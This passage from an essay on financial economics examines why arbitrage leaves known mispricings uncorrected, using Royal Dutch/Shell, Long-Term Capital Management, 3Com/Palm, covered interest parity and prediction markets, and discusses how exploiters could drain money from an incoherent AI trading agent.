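Shleifer and Vishny model this with three groups. Noise traders are too pessimistic about an asset. Specialist arbitrageurs know its true value. Outside investors give the arbitrageurs money but don't understand their trades, so they judge the arbitrageurs by results.

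The asset is worth 1, and everyone will know this at time 3. One unit is for sale, so its price equals the amount people spend on it. At time 1, the noise traders' pessimism is 0.3, so they spend 0.7 instead of 1. The arbitrageurs have 0.2. If they invest all of it, the price is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.90. This removes two-thirds of the gap between the asset's price and its value, and anyone who buys at 0.90 will make 11% by time 3.

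At time 2, the noise traders either value the asset correctly, and the price goes to 1, or become more pessimistic. Suppose their pessimism rises to 0.4, so they spend only 0.6. If the arbitrageurs could restore their funds to 0.2, the price would be 0.80. But the asset they hold has fallen in value, so their investors withdraw money. Shleifer and Vishny set the sensitivity of withdrawals at 1.2, so for every 1% the arbitrageurs lose, the money they manage shrinks by 1.2%.

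The price now depends on the arbitrageurs' funds, and their funds depend on the price:

price = 0.6 + funds

funds = 0.2 × [1 − 1.2 × (1 − price/0.90)]

The two equations have one solution, a price of 0.7636 and funds of 0.1636. The arbitrageurs have lost about 15% on the asset, and their funds have fallen by about 18%.

The table compares this result with three simpler cases, all of which follow from the same equations.

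| If pessimism deepens from 0.3 to 0.4 | Price at time 1 | Funds at time 2 | Price at time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arbitrageurs | 0.70 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Arbitrageurs can restore their capital | 0.90 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| They can't replace losses, but nobody withdraws money | 0.90 | 0.171 | 0.771 |
| They can't replace losses, and investors withdraw money | 0.90 | 0.164 | 0.764 |

Arbitrageurs still raise the time 2 price from 0.60 to 0.7636, but they help least when the opportunity is best. They cut their share of the asset from 22.2% to 21.4%, even though buying at that price would return 31% by time 3, almost three times the return available at time 1. Larger shocks make this problem worse. In this example, each further 0.01 of pessimism at time 2 lowers the price by about 0.0136, compared with only 0.01 if the arbitrageurs could restore their capital.

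Shleifer and Vishny put most of their emphasis on withdrawals, but in their own numbers the direct loss of capital matters more, accounting for almost four-fifths of the difference between 0.80 and 0.7636. Withdrawals make the arbitrageurs sell, when they would otherwise have kept their holdings unchanged.

The withdrawals can be rational even though they look foolish. An investor who sees a loss can't tell whether the arbitrageur was unlucky or is incompetent. If arbitrageurs differ widely in ability, a loss is a good reason to suspect incompetence.

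Arbitrageurs who foresee this may also hold back at the start. In the example, they invest everything at time 1 only if the chance of deeper pessimism is below 35%. If that chance is 50%, they invest 0.1743 and keep the rest in cash. The price at time 1 is then 0.8743 instead of 0.90, so the risk of a wider gap later widens the gap at the start. If pessimism does deepen, the price at time 2 is 0.7766.

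### Objections to the model

Shleifer and Vishny accept that arbitrageurs have some protection when prices move moderately, because investors may be slow to withdraw their money and different kinds of trade seldom all lose at once. But they expect this protection to fail in extreme conditions. Most funds let investors leave fairly quickly. Some bar withdrawals for one to three years, but such terms are uncommon because they can leave investors stuck with a bad manager. Lenders often act even faster, and usually demand repayment once the collateral is worth little more than the loan. Inside a firm, a boss who isn't sure of a trader's ability may close the trade. An arbitrageur who fears being forced to sell may also sell early.

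It is harder to explain why other arbitrageurs with spare cash don't step in. Shleifer and Vishny admit that enough of them would undo the effect, but argue that by the time a gap is very wide, most people who understand it have already bet against it, and outsiders lack the experience and reputation to raise money for an unfamiliar market. They point to American bank shares in 1990–91. Many investors who specialize in cheap shares bought as prices fell, lost most of the money they managed as prices fell further, and had to sell. The shares then did very well, but many of the funds had not survived long enough to benefit.

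Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that arbitrage could destabilize prices only if arbitrageurs lost money on average, which seems implausible. Shleifer and Vishny's model is consistent with this, because its arbitrageurs make money on average but lose it when prices are most wrong. Shleifer and Vishny also concede that their account fits obscure opportunities better than famous ones, because more people learn to exploit the famous ones over time.

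The reply about outside cash depends on how specialized arbitrageurs are and how much they have already committed, and a model can't settle either question. But real price gaps that were large, simple and widely known give some idea of how much it takes to keep arbitrageurs away.

### Royal Dutch and Shell

In 1907, the Dutch oil company Royal Dutch and the British oil company Shell agreed to combine their businesses but keep separate shares. They split the group's net cash flow 60:40, so all the Royal Dutch shares together should have been worth one and a half times all the Shell shares together, whatever the price of oil.

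Royal Dutch and Shell shares rarely traded at the correct price ratio. In *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies*, De Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk (2009) studied this pair and eleven similar ones between 1980 and 2002. They measured gaps in logarithms, which are close to ordinary percentages when the gap is small. On this measure, the ratio between Royal Dutch and Shell was wrong by 10% on average, and Royal Dutch ranged from 36% too cheap to 20% too expensive.

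The price gaps seem to arise partly from where the shares trade. *The Characteristics and Trading Behaviour of Dual-Listed Companies* (2003), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports Froot and Dabora's finding that each twin's share price moves with the stock market on which it mostly trades. De Jong and colleagues found the same pattern in all twelve pairs. They also tested whether currencies, time zones or taxes could explain the gaps. Currencies and time zones can't, because the gaps were almost the same when both twins traded in New York in dollars. Tax is harder to rule out, since different investors pay different taxes on dividends. But the gaps changed far more than tax rules did, and abolishing a major British tax on company dividends had no significant effect on them.

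An earlier study by Rosenthal and Young, covering the 1980s, concluded that trading costs would have wiped out the profits from trading on the price gaps. De Jong and colleagues studied more pairs over more years and were more positive. They simulated an arbitrageur who bought the cheap twin and sold the expensive one whenever the gap passed 10%, then closed the trade when the gap fell to 5% or after a year. After trading costs, the 127 completed trades earned an average of 1.18% a month, and only 11 lost money. Royal Dutch and Shell were among the less rewarding pairs, at 0.49% a month.

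The simulated profits depended heavily on how long the arbitrageur could hold a trade. When every trade had to be closed after a month, 140 out of 288 lost money. With no time limit, none of the 112 completed trades lost money, though this leaves out any that were still open when the data ended. The longest took about five years. Under a stricter rule, in which the arbitrageur waited for the gap to fall to 1%, one trade took almost nine years.

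Even a trade that eventually profits can lose heavily first. Unilever's Dutch and British shares, another twin pair, had a price gap of about 10% in January 1980. Someone who bet on the gap closing would have seen it widen to 39% in August 1981 before it fell below 5% in May 1983. Over one in ten of the simulated one-year trades led to demands for more margin, which arbitrageurs had to meet by selling part of their holding after the gap had moved against them.

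If arbitrageurs stayed away because the wait was long and uncertain, the gaps should have closed once the wait had an end date, and they mostly did. During the study, the companies behind six of the twelve pairs announced that they would merge their twin shares into one. The gap between the twins of Dexia, a French and Belgian bank, went from 9.2% to 0.1% in a day. At the insurer Zürich it went from 8.3% to 0.3% in two days. Gaps at two other companies closed less completely, but those companies had promised extra payments to one group of shareholders. A merger also removes any other differences between the twins, so these cases don't isolate the effect of waiting. They do show that traders knew about the gaps and could close them quickly when they had a reason to.

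Royal Dutch and Shell announced their merger on 28 October 2004 and completed it the following July. By then, one very well-informed exploiter had lost a lot of money on the gap between their share prices.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that began trading in 1994, had among its partners John Meriwether, perhaps the most admired bond trader of his generation, and the financial economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes. *Arbitrage* (MacKenzie 2006) tells the fund's story from interviews with partners and rivals. In August 1997, the fund held $126 billion in assets, of which $6.7 billion was its own capital and the rest was borrowed. Borrowing on this scale was normal in its business, because most price gaps are far too small to be worth trading without it.

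In 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than they should have relative to Shell's. The fund bought Shell shares and sold Royal Dutch short, borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The dividends didn't cover the cost of financing the trade, so the fund could profit only if the gap narrowed. It expected a change in British tax law to narrow it. DNA India's *A fat tail that almost whipped Wall Street into oblivion*, drawing on a book by Lowenstein, puts the trade at $2.3 billion, half on each side.

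Instead, the gap began to widen in early 1998, for reasons that are still unclear, and it sometimes exceeded 17% during the financial crisis that followed Russia's default on 17 August. If the trade was as large as Lowenstein reports, a move from 8% to 17% would mean a paper loss of roughly $100 million. The fund could withstand that loss by itself, and about two-thirds of its losses came from two other kinds of trade. But it couldn't withstand losing on nearly everything at once, and in August alone it lost 44% of its capital.

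MacKenzie attributes this to imitation. The fund's success had led other banks and hedge funds to make many of the same trades. In July the investment bank Salomon Brothers closed its American arbitrage desk and sold its holdings quickly, which pushed prices against everyone with similar holdings. After the Russian default, other imitators began to lose money, and they sold too, because their investors withdrew or their managers lost their nerve. Otherwise unrelated trades held by the same firms began to lose money at the same time. For example, the price of insurance against large swings in share prices rose much more on the five stock indices where the fund had sold such insurance than in Japan, where it hadn't.

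On 2 September, Meriwether wrote to investors about the August loss and invited them to put in more money, since the wider price gaps now offered larger potential profits. This was reasonable, and arbitrageurs with unlimited capital would do the same. But the letter leaked within minutes, and the banks that traded with the fund began preparing for its collapse. Their contracts required the fund to hand over collateral as prices moved against it. Few real trades were taking place, so the banks had some freedom to choose the prices used to calculate that collateral, and they chose ones that hurt the fund. This cost it about $1 billion on one type of trade. Late in September, fourteen banks put in $3.6 billion and took 90% of the fund. The previous owners kept $400 million, a tenth of what they had recently had.

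The price gap between Royal Dutch and Shell disappeared in the spring of 2001, as the fund had bet it would, but the banks had finished selling the fund's holdings by December 1999.

This fits Shleifer and Vishny's model well, with one important difference. The fund had required its investors to stay for at least three years, so they couldn't withdraw their money after losses, as investors in the model do. The outcome was still much the same. The imitators' investors could withdraw, and the fund's own cash went to the banks on the other side of its trades. Shleifer and Vishny had warned that creditors might matter as much as investors, or more.

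### 3Com and Palm

Arbitrageurs who run out of time or money can do little about a price gap with no closing date. The gap between 3Com and Palm had a closing date less than a year away, and the trade carried very little risk, but the gap still lasted over two months.

3Com, a profitable maker of computer networks, owned Palm, which made hand-held computers. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public. It said it would give the rest to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share was therefore a claim on about 1.5 Palm shares plus part of 3Com's other assets, including more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

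In *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, Lamont and Thaler (2003) calculate the size of the gap. Palm closed its first day at $95.06. At the more exact ratio of 1.525 Palm shares per 3Com share, a 3Com share should have cost at least $145, but it cost $81.81, down from $104.13 the day before. These prices imply that the rest of 3Com was worth minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion in total. A company's shares can't be worth less than nothing, because shareholders aren't liable for its debts.

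The mistake was public knowledge by the next day, when the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* explained it. Anyone who wanted Palm could have bought it through 3Com for about 44% less and received the rest of 3Com free. The Palm shares in public hands were worth about $2.5 billion at that day's price, so on paper their owners were overpaying by about $1.1 billion.

To profit from this without betting on Palm itself, an arbitrageur had to buy 3Com and sell Palm short, but there were hardly any Palm shares to borrow. 3Com still held about 95% of them and had legal and tax reasons not to lend them. Many of the others belonged to small investors, whose shares seldom reach the lending market. Arbitrageurs who found shares paid as much as 35% a year to borrow them, and the lender could ask for them back at any time.

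Traders could bet against Palm with options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price, but this was expensive too. On 17 March, when Palm traded at $55.25, using options to bet on a fall by May was equivalent to selling the share for $47.55. That is a cost of 14% for two months, or about 119% a year. When Lamont and Thaler value Palm at the price implied by longer-dated options, the rest of 3Com comes out at plus $1.56 a share, compared with minus $16.26 using share prices. The cost of betting against Palm therefore used up almost all of the apparent profit. Lamont found a few small gaps in the options market and made some money from them, but he and Thaler suspect that even a few million dollars of trading would have closed those gaps.

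Short sales of Palm rose from 19% of the shares available to the public in the first month to 45% in the second and 148% by mid-July. The figure can exceed 100% because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. As short selling put more shares on the market, the gap shrank. It closed after 47 trading days, when 3Com announced that the tax authorities had approved its plan. This suggests that doubts about whether the plan would go ahead had also contributed to the gap.

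Palm was an extreme case, but there were others. Lamont and Thaler looked at 18 similar sales between 1996 and 2000 and found that 6 clearly implied a negative value for the rest of the parent company.

Expensive borrowing explains why sceptics didn't correct Palm's price, but not why anyone paid it. Lamont and Thaler point out that however many shares short sellers borrow, somebody must own $2.5 billion of Palm without earning anything from lending it. Those owners were irrational in Lamont and Thaler's loose sense of the word, and they could go on overpaying because almost nobody could supply them with more Palm shares.

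### How far the comparison with an AI agent goes

*Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010) sorts the costs arbitrageurs face into risk, the cost of selling short, limits on borrowing, and limits on the capital investors will provide. An exploiter trying to take money from an incoherent AI agent may face versions of all four. The exploiter may have to buy goods before the agent will trade for them, or persuade a backer to pay for an attack whose logic the backer can't check. The agent's owner may also limit how much the agent can trade. That limit would work rather like the shortage of Palm shares, because the amount anyone could take would be small even if everyone knew about the flaw.

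But a price gap that survives for years doesn't show that an incoherent agent has survived for years, because prices come out of trades between many people and can be inconsistent with each other even if each of those people is coherent. Gromb and Vayanos give examples. A fund that tracks a stock index has to buy a company's shares when they join the index. Between 1989 and 2000, shares joining the S&P 500 rose by an average of 5.5% on the day of the announcement and by another 3.5% before they were added. In Britain, a 2004 law made pension funds use the yield on long-term inflation-linked government bonds to value what they owed. The funds bought so many of those bonds that by January 2006 the longest yielded 0.48%, compared with a historical average of about 3%. The buyers in both examples had good reasons for what they did, given their rules.

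An arbitrageur profits when a mistake goes away and loses if it first gets worse, whereas someone running a money pump profits for as long as the mistake lasts. If the coffee drinker became willing to pay 5 pence for each swap instead of 1, the exploiter would earn more, but a similar change in the price of Royal Dutch cost Long-Term Capital Management a lot of money. In principle, the exploiter running a money pump has the 3 pence by the end of the round and doesn't have to wait for prices to converge.

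Some pumps involve waiting, as the one for grocery shoppers would. The coffee drinker could also stop halfway through a round, but at worst the exploiter would be left with the wrong cup of coffee. Exploiting an AI agent could be like either case, depending on what the agent trades and how fast.

Money pumps are also less likely than arbitrage to remove the mistakes they exploit. When arbitrageurs buy Shell and sell Royal Dutch, their trades push the two prices together even if nobody learns anything. But taking 3 pence from the coffee drinker does not correct the mistake unless someone responds to the loss.

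The closest thing to a money pump in the stock market is probably a company's share that trades in two countries and that its owner can convert from one listing to the other. An arbitrageur can buy it in the cheaper market, convert it and sell it in the more expensive one almost at once. De Jong and colleagues cite research by Gagnon and Karolyi showing that price gaps between such listings are typically below 1%. An AI agent that anyone could trade with instantly, repeatedly and at little cost would be in much the same position as those shares, and it would lose far more money from its mistakes than the history of Royal Dutch and Shell suggests.

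## How fast known mispricings shrink

Royal Dutch and Shell shares were mispriced relative to each other for decades, and 3Com and Palm shares for 47 trading days. These two cases don't show what usually happens to a mispricing once traders know about it, but economists have also tracked larger groups of price gaps in shares, currencies and prediction markets. Their results are easier to interpret if we distinguish how fast a gap shrinks from the size at which it stops shrinking.

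Suppose a gap starts at 10 cents and trading on it costs 2 cents. Nobody gains by pushing it below 2 cents, so that is its floor. If traders remove half of the rest each week, the gap will be 6 cents after one week, 4 cents after two and 3 cents after three:

gap = floor + (starting gap − floor) × ½^(time ÷ half-life)

Finding the gap sooner shortens its half-life, but lowering the floor requires cheaper trading. For an incoherent agent, a short half-life and a high floor would mean that exploiters quickly take advantage of its expensive mistakes but never pursue those too small to be worth exploiting.

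### Share-price patterns after publication

Finance journals regularly report traits that predict which shares will do well, such as a low price relative to sales or a recent rise in price. Economists call these patterns anomalies. They are useful here because each has a publication date, after which anyone can read how to exploit it.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, reconstructed 97 predictors from 80 published studies. For most of them, they simulated an investor who bought the fifth of shares predicted to do best and sold short the fifth predicted to do worst. They compared returns in three periods: the years the original study covered (27 on average), the almost five years between the end of that data and publication, and the years from publication to 2013.

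The average predictor that McLean and Pontiff studied earned 0.58% a month in the original data. Its return was 26% lower between the end of the data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Some of the fall could be due to luck, because researchers who test many predictors will find some that worked only by chance. Few traders would have known about a predictor before publication, so luck can explain at most about 26 percentage points of the 58% fall. McLean and Pontiff attribute the rest, at least 32 percentage points, to traders who learned from the published research.

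Their estimates for shorter periods imply roughly the following returns:

| Period | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
| Original data | 0.58% |
| First year after the data end | 0.58% |
| From then until two years after publication | under 0.38% |
| Third year after publication | 0.17% |
| Fourth year | 0.15% |
| Fifth year | 0.38% |
| All later years | 0.24% |

These figures are too noisy to give a precise half-life, as the fifth year shows. But most of the fall had happened by the third year after publication, and after more than five years the return was still about two-fifths of the original. McLean and Pontiff could reject both the hypothesis that publication has no effect on the return and the hypothesis that publication eliminates it.

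Returns fell least for predictors that compare a share's price with the company's accounts and most for those that use only prices and trading data, although the differences were not statistically reliable. They also fell furthest for the predictors with the highest original returns, as one would expect if arbitrageurs go after the largest profits first. Returns stayed higher where arbitrage costs more, mainly in small, rarely traded shares and shares whose prices swing for reasons unrelated to the wider market. This supports the idea that mispricings shrink only to a floor that depends on the arbitrageur's costs.

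Trading became cheaper over the same decades, which could have reduced returns even without publication. McLean and Pontiff checked this by comparing each predictor with the others in the same month, and the fall after publication was still 53%. The remaining two-fifths may overstate how much mispricing survived, because investors may demand extra return for holding risky shares, and publication gives them no reason to stop. It also overstates what an arbitrageur could keep, since it doesn't subtract trading costs.

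Some of the apparent decay may not involve arbitrage either. According to *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, the fall in return per unit of risk has been 5 percentage points larger for each later year of publication. This could be because more money is now invested in exploiting new anomalies, or because researchers have tested so many traits that more of their discoveries are flukes. The other main predictors of decay, including the number of steps needed to calculate the trait, suggest flukes. If so, some newer anomalies seem to disappear quickly because the assets were never mispriced.

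### The same dollar at two interest rates

The foreign-exchange market has a gap that is much harder to dismiss as a fluke. Suppose that a euro costs $1.10, that one-year interest rates are 5% in dollars and 3% in euros, and that a bank can do the following:

1. It borrows $1,000,000 for a year, so it will owe $1,050,000.
2. It exchanges the dollars for €909,091 and lends them at 3%, so it will receive €936,364.
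3. On the same day, it agrees to sell those euros in a year's time at a fixed price of $1.1235 each, which will bring in $1,052,005.
4. After a year it repays its loan and keeps $2,005.

The bank fixes every price on the first day, so later changes in the euro's value don't affect its profit. In this invented example, the bank borrows dollars at 5% and earns 5.2% on them, a gap of 0.2 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the price of a euro for future delivery is $1.10 × 1.05 ÷ 1.03, or about $1.1214. The rule that the price should equal this amount is called covered interest parity.

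Gaps in covered interest parity were very small and temporary from the early 1970s until the 2008 financial crisis, as Money and Banking's *Rewriting the textbook covered interest parity* (2016) recounts. Large banks traded on the gaps whenever it was profitable, which kept them small. Since then the gaps have been large and persistent. In *Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity* (2018), Du, Tepper and Verdelhan found that neither default risk nor trading costs explain them for major currencies.

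Their main explanation is regulation. The trade is nearly riskless, but it adds $1,000,000 to the bank's balance sheet, and regulators require banks to fund part of their balance sheets with shareholders' money. Suppose that part is 5% and shareholders want a 10% return. The bank borrows only $950,000, which costs it $47,500 in interest. Of the $52,005 that the trade earns, $4,505 is left for the shareholders, a return of 9% on their $50,000. The bank turns down the free money. The smallest gap worth trading on is:

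floor = shareholders' share × (return they want − borrowing rate) = 0.05 × (10% − 5%) = 0.25 percentage points

If the required share were 3%, the floor would be 0.15 points and the bank would accept the same trade.

The best evidence for this explanation is the timing of the gaps. Banks report their balance sheets at the end of each quarter, and a one-month contract appears in the report only if it is still running on that date. Du and colleagues found that the gaps are particularly large for contracts that do appear. Ignorance of the opportunity wouldn't produce this pattern. In a 2016 version of the paper, Du and colleagues also found that the gaps are smaller after accounting for the balance-sheet costs of borrowing dollars.

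Balance-sheet costs explain why banks leave a gap open, but not why it opens. *The failure of covered interest parity*, by Borio, Iqbal and colleagues, emphasizes demand for protection against currency movements. For example, a European insurer that owns American bonds may want to fix the price at which it will later convert dollars back into euros. If many insurers do this at once, they push up the price of euros for future delivery, and somebody has to take the other side. Slides by Cenedese, Della Corte and Wang (2018), titled *Currency Mispricing and Dealer Balance Sheets*, cite research showing that, because of trading costs, only large banks can exploit the gap.

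In March 2026, Kubitza, Sigaux and Vandeweyer (2026) still described the gaps in major currency pairs as large and persistent. Borner and Sorg (2026), in *CIP violations as functional components of the dynamic cross-currency basis curve*, split the gap between the dollar and the Swiss franc into a slow-moving level, a temporary change in the difference between short and long contracts, and sharp movements around quarter-ends. The quarter-end movements have a short half-life. The slow-moving level looks like a floor, and it has outlasted the crisis by well over a decade even though every large bank in the market knows the formula.

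### Prices that should add up to one dollar

Prediction markets sell contracts that pay $1 if a particular event happens. Suppose an election has three candidates, and contracts on them cost 40, 35 and 20 cents. Someone who buys all three pays 95 cents and receives $1 whoever wins. If the contracts instead cost 42, 38 and 26 cents, they total $1.06, and a trader can profit by betting against every candidate. Those bets cost 58, 62 and 74 cents, or $1.94 in total, and pay $2 because two of the three candidates must lose.

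Prices therefore have to add up to $1, as long as exactly one of the listed outcomes must happen. If a fourth candidate could win, the 95-cent set might pay nothing. The trade is a Dutch book against the market, though not necessarily against any one trader.

Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, records its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can look for people who made money this way. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, examined markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025 and estimated that traders made $39.6 million. About $10.6 million came from the "yes" and "no" sides of single questions and $29 million from sets of outcomes like the three candidates. Less than $100,000 came from logically related markets. The most successful account made $2.0 million in 4,049 transactions, and the top ten together made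 $8.2 million. Several of the ten traded so often that they were probably computer programs.

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, put the figure for the same twelve months at $291,424, less than a hundredth as much, mainly because they used a stricter definition. Saguillo and colleagues combined purchases that an account made up to about an hour apart. A trader who buys "yes" for 45 cents, waits 40 minutes and then buys "no" for 45 cents has made 10 cents, but could have lost money if the price had moved the other way. Gebele and colleagues counted only complete sets that a trader assembled within ten minutes, or bought and converted into other assets within about ten seconds. They also left out trades between the two sides of one question, because Polymarket displays a single list of offers in two ways.

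The stricter figure is a better estimate of guaranteed profits, but it is probably too low because it leaves out traders who sensibly skipped an outcome with almost no chance. The $10.6 million from single questions is especially doubtful. Gebele and colleagues checked 308 million messages from Polymarket's data feed over a week in May 2026, and the two sides matched except for 20 isolated errors in the feed.

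Gebele and colleagues estimated a total profit of $1.12 million across all the events in their data, which Polymarket had listed by the end of 2025. Conversions produced 97% of that profit, and ten addresses took about three-quarters of the conversion profits. The total excludes $382,000 that three addresses made in seven minutes one night in December 2025, which looked more like coordinated transfers than arbitrage.

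### Seconds or most of an hour

Price gaps in basketball betting often close within seconds. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, recorded the best offers every few seconds during 173 games in February and March 2026. They found seven usable gaps within single markets, with a median length of 3.6 seconds, and may have missed shorter ones. Gaps between related markets were more common. A team that wins by at least two points has also won the game, so a bet on the first should never cost more than a bet on the second. Cheng and colleagues found 290 violations of this kind of rule, half of which lasted 16 seconds or less.

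These gaps were also worth very little money. The median return was about 1%, and in 77% of cases sellers offered an average of only about 15 contracts at the wrong price. A 1% return on roughly $15 of contracts is about 15 cents.

Gaps last longer when traders can't get their money back quickly. Polymarket lets traders convert some sets of contracts before the event is over. In the three-candidate election, bets against A and B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, the same as $1 in cash plus a bet on C. Polymarket will swap the two bets for the cash and the bet on C, but it won't do the reverse. A trader who could profit from the reverse swap usually has to buy a complete set and wait for the result.

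In offers from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 profitable episodes in the direction that the platform supports and 2,098 in the other. Both directions involve the same events and similar arithmetic, so traders are probably not much worse at finding one than the other, although the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The researchers also wrote a prototype for the missing swap, which would add little to the cost of a transaction, so this floor could fall sharply if the platform changed its software.

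The lengths of these gaps fall into two groups. Of the 624 episodes whose length the researchers examined, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. Most of the others ended within seconds, with a median of 16 seconds in the unsupported direction. An average across all the episodes would describe neither group. The short gaps have a half-life of seconds, while the long ones seem to be at or near a floor, at least for as long as the researchers watched them.

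### What it costs to wait

For most of 2025, a Polymarket contract that paid $1 if Jesus Christ did not return that year cost about 96 cents. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, argue that contracts can trade at such prices even if traders put the chance of the Second Coming below 4%, because a buyer's money is locked up until the platform settles the contract and could have earned interest elsewhere. From contracts whose outcome was almost certain, they estimate that traders required an average return of about 3% to 7% a year, depending on the method.

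At 4% annual interest, a certain dollar that arrives in six months is worth about 98 cents today, so a gap of 2 cents can last even if everybody knows about it. If the dollar arrives in a week, the same calculation allows a gap of less than a tenth of a cent. Prices for near-certain outcomes stayed closer to $1 on Kalshi, a rival platform that pays interest on customers' money. The platforms differ in other ways, but this fits the idea that lost interest limits how far the gap can shrink.

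Price gaps between platforms are larger than lost interest can explain. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) reports that prices for the same event, matched across ten platforms, typically differed by 2% to 4% after trading costs, even in the busiest markets. Most of these events were open for several weeks. At 4% annual interest, tying up money for six weeks costs only about 0.5%.

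Other barriers must explain much of the rest. Kalshi mainly serves Americans, while Polymarket has operated under different legal restrictions, so many traders could use only one of them. Platforms can also settle similar bets differently. Both offered bets on New York's highest temperature, but Kalshi used a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used one at LaGuardia Airport. A trader who took opposite sides on the two platforms could have lost both bets.

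Gebele and Matthes simulated a trader who always took the highest-yielding gap between platforms and held it to the end. The trader made 1,219% in 800 days from 15 trades. This return may not mean that arbitrageurs were simply slow, because Gebele and Matthes assumed that the trader could legally use every platform, and we can't tell from a percentage return how much money a trader could have put into those gaps.

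### If AI makes exploiters cheaper

These floors might not last if AI greatly reduces the cost of exploitation. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The rate depends heavily on the measure. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold for the price of some levels of performance.

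Suppose the cost of searching for exploitable preferences fell at Epoch AI's rate. The invented £500 search for the coffee drinker's cycle would cost £38 after a year and £2.96 after two. An agent that could lose £300 would be safe at the original price, but after a year an exploiter could make £262 from it. After two years, an exploiter could make 4p from an agent that stops trading once it has lost £3. Cheaper search would not help an exploiter who spends 1p to arrange each 1p trade.

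Academic publication has already given markets something close to effortless search, since any trader can read a result that took researchers years to find. After publication, the average anomaly lost a little over two-fifths of its remaining return, which is a large drop but leaves more than half. The formula for the currency trade has been in textbooks for decades. In the 2024 American presidential election, Polymarket and Kalshi were obviously taking bets on the same contest, yet the gap between their prices averaged about 3 cents after trading costs in the period before election night. Part of the reason was that Polymarket would pay out when the media named a winner and Kalshi only after the inauguration.

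AI makes more difference when mispricings are hard to find. Saguillo and colleagues had a language model compare 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 election. It marked 1,576 as related, an automatic check reduced these to 374, and the researchers kept 13 after reading them. Gebele and Matthes used language models to match over 100,000 events across platforms, and fewer than 2% of the matches were wrong. The work used about 200 million tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge), which would cost $200 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. Their price data end in 2025, so they can't show whether searches this cheap have since narrowed the price gaps.

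The median profit per conversion on Polymarket has fallen as more traders have joined in. It was about $1 until July 2024, 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and 8 cents by early 2026, halving roughly every five months. Gebele and colleagues think competition is a likely cause, though the mix of markets also changed. Little of this should be credited to language models, because an ordinary program can add up three prices.

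Early AI traders did badly when they had to find their own opportunities. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each of real money to trade without human direction from January to March 2026. They lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi and an average of 1% on Polymarket, where they started a month later and could choose from every market. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), an agent using a small language model lost money on historical data, while a simple trading rule made a profit. These results are weak evidence about current exploiters, because much stronger models have replaced all of these and because the agents in *Prediction Arena* were trying to forecast events better than other traders, which is harder than spotting inconsistent prices.

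Better models should shorten half-lives in all three settings, but they can't reduce the capital a regulator requires or make an election finish sooner. They should lower the floor only where it consists of search, analysis or the labour of trading. An exploiter who targets an incoherent AI agent may face mostly those costs, especially if the agent accepts small trades that settle at once. In that case, cheaper AI would make it worthwhile to exploit mistakes that used to be too small to matter. It would also help the developer, who can inspect the agent before anyone else can trade with it. At the same rate of decline, the £50 repair from the earlier example would cost less than £4 after a year.

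## Whether competition punishes or removes irrational traders and firms

Cheaper search would also bring in more exploiters, but an incoherent agent may lose less to ten competing exploiters than to one. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. In a competitive equilibrium, supply equals demand and everyone trades at the same prices, which nobody has the power to set. The theorem holds for any time-separable preferences, meaning that the consumer values each period's consumption separately and adds up the results. It also holds however wrong the consumer is about their own future behaviour.

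### One exploiter or several

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example with a consumer called Naif. In pounds, Naif has £3 to spend on Monday, £2 on Tuesday and £1 on Wednesday. Spending an amount c in one day is worth ln c, its natural logarithm, so each extra pound matters less than the last. Naif also cares twice as much about today as about any later day:

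value on Monday = ln(Monday) + ½ × [ln(Tuesday) + ln(Wednesday)]

value on Tuesday = ln(Tuesday) + ½ × ln(Wednesday)

On Monday, Naif wants to spend equal amounts on Tuesday and Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, Naif will want to spend twice as much that day as on Wednesday, but doesn't foresee this change.

Suppose only one exploiter can trade with Naif. On Monday the exploiter offers to replace Naif's original £3, £2 and £1 for the three days with £2.91, £1.46 and £1.46. Naif values the two exactly equally and accepts, and the exploiter keeps the 17p difference. On Tuesday the exploiter offers £1.84 and 92p for the remaining two days. Naif again finds this just acceptable, and the exploiter keeps another 16p. Naif now has less to spend on every day than at the start.

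If several exploiters compete, one who tries to keep 17p on Monday will lose Naif's business to a rival who keeps only 10p. Competition pushes their takings to zero, so Naif trades at even prices on both days.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naif's original money | £3.00 | £2.00 | £1.00 | £6.00 |
| One exploiter, after Monday's trade | £2.91 | £1.46 | £1.46 | £5.83 |
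| One exploiter, after Tuesday's trade | £2.91 | £1.84 | £0.92 | £5.67 |
| Competing exploiters, after Monday's trade | £3.00 | £1.50 | £1.50 | £6.00 |
| Competing exploiters, after Tuesday's trade | £3.00 | £2.00 | £1.00 | £6.00 |

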